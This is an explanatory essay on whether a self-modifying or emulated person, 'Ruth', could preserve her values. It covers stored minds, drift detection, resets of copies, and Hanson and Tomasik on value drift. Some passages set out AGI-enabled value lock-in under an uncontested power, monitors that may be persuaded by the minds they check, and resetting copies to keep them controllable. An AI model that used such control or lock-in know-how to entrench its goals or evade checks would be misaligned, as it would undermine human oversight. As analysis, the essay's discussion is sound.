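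According to a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, one possible argument for trusting reflection holds only for someone whose values are still unformed. The argument is that Ruth gains by following the procedures if they converge and loses nothing if they don't, because then no outcome is better than another. But a person with firm convictions can lose them by following a procedure that might as easily have led elsewhere, and by their present standards that is a real loss. Ruth could reasonably let reflection decide about the radio but not about her love for her daughter.

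### Evidence about convergence

The best evidence would come from people who started with the same values and reflected in different ways for a long time. Whether the gap between them grew or shrank would matter more than its size at any moment. If each new thought moved people one step in a random direction, they would typically be about 10 steps from their starting point after 100 thoughts, and about 100 steps away after 10,000. If something kept pulling them back to the same conclusions, they would stop drifting apart. Nobody can run this experiment on ordinary people, though an engineer could try it with copies of Ruth.

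Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which asks whether people would come to agree about what makes the future good, warns against reading too much into current agreement. Two people who walk from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whatever directions they take, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Similarly, most people have done little moral reflection, so their views may be close only because they haven't reflected enough to diverge.

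People may agree on means while differing about ends. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter both want people to be healthy. If they could shape a life as they liked, the first might choose constant pleasure with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, which the second would consider a poor life. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president reported a revelation, but the American government had been pressing it to do so for years. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

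The World Values Survey, which compares attitudes in many countries, offers more encouraging evidence. As societies industrialize and then come to depend more on knowledge, they tend to move from traditional to secular values and from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. Forethought doubts that this shows reflection leading people to the same conclusions. The change may be a single large shift that could have gone another way, or an effect of economic conditions that will change. It also looks like progress partly because the people judging it have modern values. The evidence is even weaker for Ruth's purposes, because it compares societies and generations, and she wants to know where one person's reflection would lead.

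Deliberative polls come closer to testing how reflection affects people's values. Researchers question a random sample of people about an issue, give them balanced information and a few days to discuss it, and then question them again. People often change their minds. But the discussions are short, everyone usually reads the same material, and the questions are mostly about policy. If the participants agree more at the end, they may have corrected factual mistakes without their values becoming more alike. To test whether order matters, researchers would have to give similar groups the same arguments in different orders and follow them for years.

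Correcting mistakes should still produce some convergence. If two people disagree about euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, learning the true consequences would end the dispute. Forethought expects AI systems to be good at settling such questions, but argues that if there are no objective moral facts, too many other questions would remain open for people to agree on them. Even two people who wanted as much happiness as possible might disagree about which experiences counted as the happiest. They would also have to choose how much to trust their intuitions when a simpler theory contradicted them, and how far from their present values they were willing to go.

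This argument sets a very high standard, because Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to think the same futures nearly the best possible. Ruth could fail to meet it and still have definite values about most things in her life. For example, she can know that she wants her daughter to be happy without having an exact theory of happiness.

Even perfect convergence might leave Ruth something to decide. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could refuse to follow such a self, no matter how he came to predict it. On the theory Railton and Lewis defend, refusing might be a mistake about his own good. Carlsmith treats what you would want after reflection as one more fact about you, and you still have to choose how much authority to give it. If all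 100 Ruths gave up the radio, Ruth would have a strong reason to reconsider her evenings with it, but she could understand that reason completely and still keep them.

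## Ways a self-modifying mind could try to keep its values

Nobody can give Ruth a complete list of her values, but she may be able to protect them without one. She could store a copy of her mind from before the edit and consult it, watch for drift in her values, avoid ideas that might change her, or make only changes she can undo. She could also combine these methods, though each has a drawback.

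### A stored mind as the record

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) asks whether institutions could pursue the same goals for millions of years using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Written rules wouldn't be enough, because they leave out most of what their writers thought. For example, we can't find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have said about a moral problem that a new technology raises.

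Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds, such as emulations of particular people. When an unforeseen case comes up, an institution starts a stored mind from its saved state, explains the case and asks for a judgement. The mind has had no experiences since it was stored, so only the explanation can have changed it.

Ruth's engineer could do the same with a copy of her from just before the edit. The copy would keep her contradictions, the options she has never ranked, and any dispositions that nothing has yet triggered, like the rats' hidden liking for salt. Nobody would have to work out which parts of her brain hold her values.

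The copy has to be an emulation, not just a program that talks like Ruth. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if you asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. Ruth needs a record for the questions she never wrote about, and a program trained on her letters would be least reliable on those.

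A faithful copy of Ruth would also preserve her mood. If the engineer stores her at nine in the evening, the copy will be tired and want the radio every time it starts. A second copy from the morning would help, but the two might disagree. The stored Ruth would also have interests of her own. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. A Ruth who woke after ten years in storage would want to phone her daughter, and might resent the edited Ruth, who had been phoning her in the meantime. The edited Ruth could also ignore the stored Ruth's advice, as the middle-aged Russian wanted to ignore his younger self.

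### What error correction protects

Keeping the stored data intact is the easy part. Suppose each bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping before the next check, and the errors are independent. With three copies and a majority vote, the bit is lost only if at least two copies flip, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100 million. More efficient codes can make errors arbitrarily rare while multiplying the storage by only a small constant. The copies should be in different places, because a meteorite that hit one computer would damage all its bits together.

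Storage would not be a serious obstacle either. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that a simplified model of a mouse's brain needs 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. If human neurons needed no more than that, a similar model of Ruth's brain would fit on 1,300 to 2,600 one-terabyte drives.

The same method works for a running program. Several machines carry out each part of the computation, and the most common result goes on to the next part. But this only ensures that the program runs correctly, and a person's values can change even when it does. Suppose three machines run Ruth while she reads the novel that turns its readers into egoists. All three will calculate the same egoist, so voting won't correct the change.

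Finnveden and colleagues note that learning can change the heuristics and habits of thought in which people seem to keep their values, and can also cause something like an ontological crisis.

This is why they would start a stored mind afresh instead of protecting one that keeps running. But the stored Ruth has to learn about a case before she can judge it. If the world has changed a lot, she might need a year of reading to understand the case, and that much reading can change a person. If the engineer tells her less, her answer will be closer to the original Ruth's, but she will understand the question less well. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, doubts that human judges could usefully oversee a civilization of much faster and better-informed minds, since voters already struggle to judge policies.

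Formation Research, which studies how harmful arrangements might become permanent, proposes restarting digital minds for the opposite purpose. If an emulated dictator had to restart regularly, its values would revert to an earlier version that no longer suited the world, and other people might be able to take control. Both proposals could work because a restart preserves a mind's values but erases what it has learned about using them. Ruth could therefore consult a stored self occasionally, but restarting regularly would be a poor way for her to live.

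Formation Research also regards exact preservation as a danger. North Korea's rulers have tried to keep their regime the same, but each new leader has differed in personality and abilities. A digital ruler might never change. The group suggests adding errors to such a mind or designing it to wear out.

### Signs of drift

Suppose the edited Ruth disagrees with the stored one. She may have drifted, or she may have learned something. Finnveden and colleagues think that what counts as drift depends on the original goal, but they describe three reasons to suspect it:

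1. The later self contradicts a value that the earlier self stated so clearly that any sensible listener would notice.
2. The earlier self hears a short, faithful summary of what the later self wants, or of how it reasons, and is confident that it has broken a rule she never wanted broken.
3. The later self's judgement depends on the order in which it heard the arguments, or on something else that it agrees should be irrelevant.

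Clear contradictions are easy to recognize but may be rare. Before the edit, Ruth could write that she never wants to stop answering when her daughter rings, but she could hardly write anything as clear about the radio, because she doesn't know what she thinks about it.

The summary covers values that she never wrote down. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the earlier self object, or letting the earlier self question the later one at length. This search could raise false alarms. For example, a mother might be horrified to learn that she no longer reads to her daughter at bedtime if she doesn't know that her daughter is now thirty. The engineer should therefore let the later Ruth add whatever she thinks is missing, and see whether the earlier Ruth still objects.

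Whoever checks the later Ruth's reasoning might also be persuaded by it. As a precaution, the checker could monitor only certain parts of her mind, to see whether her goals have changed without learning why. Another precaution is to use several checkers. If a few suspect that an argument has corrupted the others, they can raise the alarm and have everyone affected go back to an earlier state.

To test whether order matters, the engineer could start 100 copies of the stored Ruth and give them the same ten arguments about a new edit, each in a different order. The copies start out identical, so if nothing else differs, any disagreement must come from the order. Order makes little difference if 97 refuse the edit and 3 accept it, but a great deal if 55 refuse and 45 accept. A hundred tosses of a fair coin come out at least as uneven as 55 to 45 more than a third of the time, so another 100 copies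 might well favour the edit.

The engineer could then look for the cause of the disagreement. Suppose 50 copies heard first that the edit would give them more time with their daughter, and the other 50 heard it last. If 40 of the first group accepted the edit and only 5 of the second group did, most of the disagreement came from the position of that argument. The copies might have views about which order was fair. Finnveden and colleagues would let the copies compare their reasoning and advise on how to inform further copies, and expect this to remove some of the arbitrariness but not all of it. The engineer should record each copy's answer before any discussion, because people sometimes change their minds just to agree with the majority.

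Even 97 copies can agree for a bad reason. A majority vote removes random errors, but not an error that affects every copy, such as a false claim in every summary. An argument can also change people's values regardless of when they hear it. If the egoist novel converted all 100 copies, they would pass the test of order. The stored Ruth would have a better chance of noticing the problem, because a summary saying that she now cares only about herself would appal her.

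### Refusing new ideas

An institution might find that some argument always makes its AI systems disagree, or always makes earlier versions reject later ones. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if the institution feared drift enough, it could stop thinking about the argument. If it had to decide anyway, it could choose an option that was clearly not a disaster, even if it wasn't the best one. It could also build simple AI systems to recognize the argument and keep it away from everyone else. A still more cautious institution could forbid philosophy altogether, or halt technology so that no new kind of case ever arose.

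Values can survive unexamined even if they are incoherent. The academic with circular preferences about his three jobs could keep those preferences for life if nobody pointed out the circle. A society could also preserve incoherent values by making sure that nobody examined them.

But the society would never correct its mistakes, and it might not be safe. If it gave up technology too early, it could be stuck on Earth when the sun makes the planet uninhabitable. It might also have to control all outsiders, who could keep inventing ideas. Finnveden and colleagues mention the method because it is possible, but they hope that few institutions would refuse to investigate philosophical questions.

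A filter that hid every unsettling book would also defeat its own purpose for many people. Ruth is curious, and if she values her curiosity, the filter would protect her other values at the expense of that one. She could filter more narrowly by having a copy of herself read a suspicious book first. If the copy became an egoist, Ruth could leave the book alone, but the copy would remember being Ruth and would probably want to go on living.

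### Why brains may be hard to improve

Ruth might prefer to accept some change, as long as it is slow and she can reverse it. Yudkowsky gives several reasons for caution. Evolution adapted each part of the brain to work with the other parts as they are. The brain can withstand the kinds of damage that its ancestors often survived, but nothing has tested whether it can withstand improvements. Each change also moves the brain further from the conditions that evolution tested, so a fifth change may be riskier than the first, even if the first four seemed to work.

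One of his examples is Williams syndrome, in which part of chromosome 7 is missing. Children with it are extremely sociable and lack the usual fear of strangers. Terrence Deacon, who studies the evolution of the brain, suggests that this may happen because the back of the cortex is smaller than normal while the front is spared, so signals from the front, including some social feelings, have more influence than usual. If Deacon is right, an engineer could change how much someone cares about company by weakening something that normally competes with the circuits for company, without touching those circuits.

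Bostrom has proposed a way to spot improvements that may have a hidden drawback. If a change had only benefits and could easily have arisen by mutation, it would probably have evolved already. So a drug that improves memory by raising the level of a natural brain chemical is suspicious, because the brain could have produced more of the chemical itself. Perhaps the drug improves memory for some things but makes people forget others.

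But evolution may have rejected a change for reasons that no longer apply. Extra brain activity uses energy, which mattered more when food was scarce. Removing fatigue might be such a change, because an emulated Ruth has no body that needs to save energy. However, fatigue might still be useful to her, for example by making her stop before she is too muddled to judge her own work.

Brains also adapt. People who lose an ability through brain damage can sometimes recover part of it as other regions take over, and most patients who have deep brain stimulation don't seem to become different people. Changes that affect every part of the brain equally may be safer still. If the engineer ran every part of Ruth twice as fast, the balance between her motives might stay the same, though she would hear her daughter talk at half speed.

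### Changing slowly and being able to go back

A cautious engineer would try each change on a copy, wait, and test the copy before changing Ruth. The wait matters because, as Yudkowsky warns, some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear. He also thinks a person's goals might shift too gradually for them to notice. Suppose each edit lowers Ruth's concern for other people by 1 point out of 100, and the engineer's test can detect only a fall of 5 points. The engineer will never detect the decline if he compares her only with Ruth before the latest edit, but he will detect it at the fifth edit if he compares her with the stored original. He could then use a line fixed in advance, like Gandhi's, to decide when to stop.

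He could reverse a change in two ways. He could restore the stored copy, which would bring back the old Ruth exactly but erase everything she had experienced since. If she had lived without fatigue for a month, she would forget a month of conversations with her daughter. Or he could restore the present Ruth's fatigue. She would keep her memories, but also any habits she had formed by working until midnight. After a month these habits might be weak, but after ten years she might keep working too much despite being tired.

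So the edit becomes harder to reverse the longer she waits, but she needs to wait to find out what it does. She could arrange for the fatigue to return automatically after a month. She would then decide whether to renew the edit with her fatigue back and her memories of living without it, much as the man with Parkinson's disease made his choice with the current off. This also avoids relying on the edited Ruth to ask for her fatigue back, which she might never want to do.

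### What researchers can record now

Nobody can store a human mind yet. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, published before the latest fruit-fly map, found that researchers had not recorded more than 90 per cent of the individual neurons in any animal's brain at once. They had come closest with young zebrafish, recording about 80 per cent of the brain, and with a small worm, recording about half its neurons. These recordings lasted only minutes or hours.

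Maps of the connections between neurons are further ahead, but mostly for small animals. The largest detailed map of a mouse's brain covered a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. Researchers were aiming for ten cubic millimetres, which is only 2 or 3 per cent of the brain. The largest such map of a human brain also covered about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 a neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. Even at $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

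The gaps in brain models would matter to someone who wanted to keep her values. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, most models leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine adjust how neurons respond. Drives such as hunger and fatigue probably depend on it, so a copy of Ruth without it might remember her evenings with the radio and feel nothing about them. Nobody knows yet which biological details a faithful copy needs. Mapping also destroys the brain, so anyone checking the copy would have to rely on recordings made before the scan.

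The fruit-fly map of 2026 doesn't solve these problems. For now, people who want a reversible change have to use methods such as drugs and deep brain stimulation, and they have no stored copy of their earlier self to restore.

### Copies that return to a saved state

If emulation becomes possible, many copies of one person could share the same values. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An employer or a government would pick a saved state of one person and examine copies thoroughly, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. It would then put many copies to work. After a short time, before experience could change a copy's values, it would delete that copy and start a fresh one from the same saved state.

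This would also make the workers more productive, because people do their best work for only part of the day. An employer could save Ruth when she was most alert, start a copy for each short task and delete it within the hour. Each copy would keep her capacity for fatigue and her love of quiet evenings, but would not run long enough to get tired or enjoy an evening.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson (2011) doubts that shared values take so little effort to maintain. He thinks Shulman imagines values as a small file that a large mind can easily store in many places. In a real mind, values may be hard to separate from everything else, and parts that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values. Finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of effort.

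This is a good objection to editing values alone, but a weaker one to restoring a whole mind, which doesn't require anyone to separate values from the rest of the mind. Hanson's objection to short-lived copies is stronger. Suppose one copy of Ruth learns accounting and another learns Portuguese. There may be no easy way to combine them into one Ruth who knows both. If the group keeps going back to a single saved state, it has to choose which skills to keep, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at every task than a specialist. Hanson expects such groups to produce far fewer new ideas.

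Hanson also thinks evolution has already made people fairly loyal to their teams, so making them more loyal might reduce something else, such as mental agility. And he thinks copies could get most of the benefits of cooperation from contracts and property rights, as people with different values do now. If so, there would be less economic reason to keep everyone's values the same.

### Whether it is right to reset a mind

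Finnveden and colleagues say that some of their methods, including frequent resets, would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds. They leave open whether AI systems could be harmed in the same way, and suggest that it might be possible to design systems that would not be.

Shulman expects some people would accept being reset because of their views about personal identity. In a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who believes survival depends on psychological similarity might see going back to last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a party. Others might think deletion is death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

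Ruth might agree to this before the engineer makes the copies, but her agreement might not settle the matter for them. Hanson thinks an emulation could accept the terms of a copy's life in advance. But a copy that has lived for a week would lose that week's experiences if it were deleted, and may no longer agree. Running each copy for longer teaches the engineer more about slow changes, but it also means the copy loses more when he deletes it. He could store the copies instead, so that they could be restarted later.

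Some tests would be cruel even if every copy survived. To show how much testers could learn about a person's motives, Finnveden and colleagues imagine thousands of conversations with copies of that person, some under great stress, some on drugs and some after years in an unfamiliar environment. This would probably reveal a great deal about Ruth. But if she wants to keep her belief that nobody should treat people this way, using the method would violate one of the values she is trying to preserve.

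### Drift and competition

Hanson thinks it is normal for values to change, and that this may be impossible to prevent for now. He and Tomasik use "drift" for almost any change in values, whether or not anyone would have approved of it. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, Hanson says that individuals fear losing control of their deepest values more than they fear being lied to, because someone whose values had changed wouldn't want to change them back. But communities, he says, let their values change freely as people copy those they admire. In his own lifetime he has seen religion and patriotism decline, parents give their children more attention, and people become much more accepting of homosexuality.

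This is a puzzle for the standard theory, in which people change their beliefs but never their values. Hanson considers whether people have a deeper value that stays the same, such as being respected by those around them, and adopt whatever values earn that respect. He is not sure that this is right. If it were, Ruth could adopt almost any new values and still count as having kept her own, as long as her friends approved. That would be consistent with the standard theory, but it wouldn't help Ruth, who wants to keep particular things, such as her patience with her daughter.

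Hanson does not think drift is harmless either. He worries that modern cultures are changing quickly without anyone checking where they are going. Tomasik quotes him as calling value drift "one of those possibly lamentable facts of life that we cannot change", at least for now.

Tomasik sees some reasons to expect that a civilization might eventually settle on fixed values. Agents with goals have a reason to protect them, and digital minds can copy themselves exactly and return to earlier states. Once fixed, the values might also last. He compares them to a golf ball that rolls around for a long time until it falls into a hole, where it stays unless something knocks it out.

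Still, Tomasik leans towards thinking preservation will be hard. A future society may consist of many minds and programs that interact without any overall goal, much as a human brain contains competing impulses. Human values have probably stayed as similar as they are partly because human brains are alike and evolve slowly, whereas digital minds would be much easier to alter. And a mind that could learn without limit might be too complicated for anyone to prove that its next version would have the same goals. Even if a civilization eventually locked in its values, he thinks they might by then be almost completely alien to us.

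Competition could also push people into changes they would rather avoid, as Shulman himself points out. If an edit made emulations more productive but might also alter their values or drive them mad, those who refused it could lose out to those who took the risk. Suppose cautious emulations double in number every ten weeks and reckless ones every nine. Starting from equal numbers, there would be twice as many reckless emulations after 90 weeks, and about 1,000 times as many after 900 weeks, or 17 years. The cautious emulations could remain unchanged and still end up as less than a thousandth of the population.

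Shulman thinks a single worldwide authority could prevent this, though he warns it could also become a permanent tyranny. *AGI and Lock-in* likewise argues that an institution could keep its values for millions of years if it had uncontested military and economic power. Tomasik's doubts are partly about whether any such institution will exist, so he could accept much of that argument and still expect values to drift.

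Ruth has no such power. She could store a copy of herself, test every edit and reject the risky ones, but she would still have to pay for the computers that run her. In the market Shulman describes, emulations copy themselves until wages barely cover the cost of running them. If employers preferred workers who never got tired, she might be able to keep her fatigue and her evenings only if someone else helped pay her running costs.
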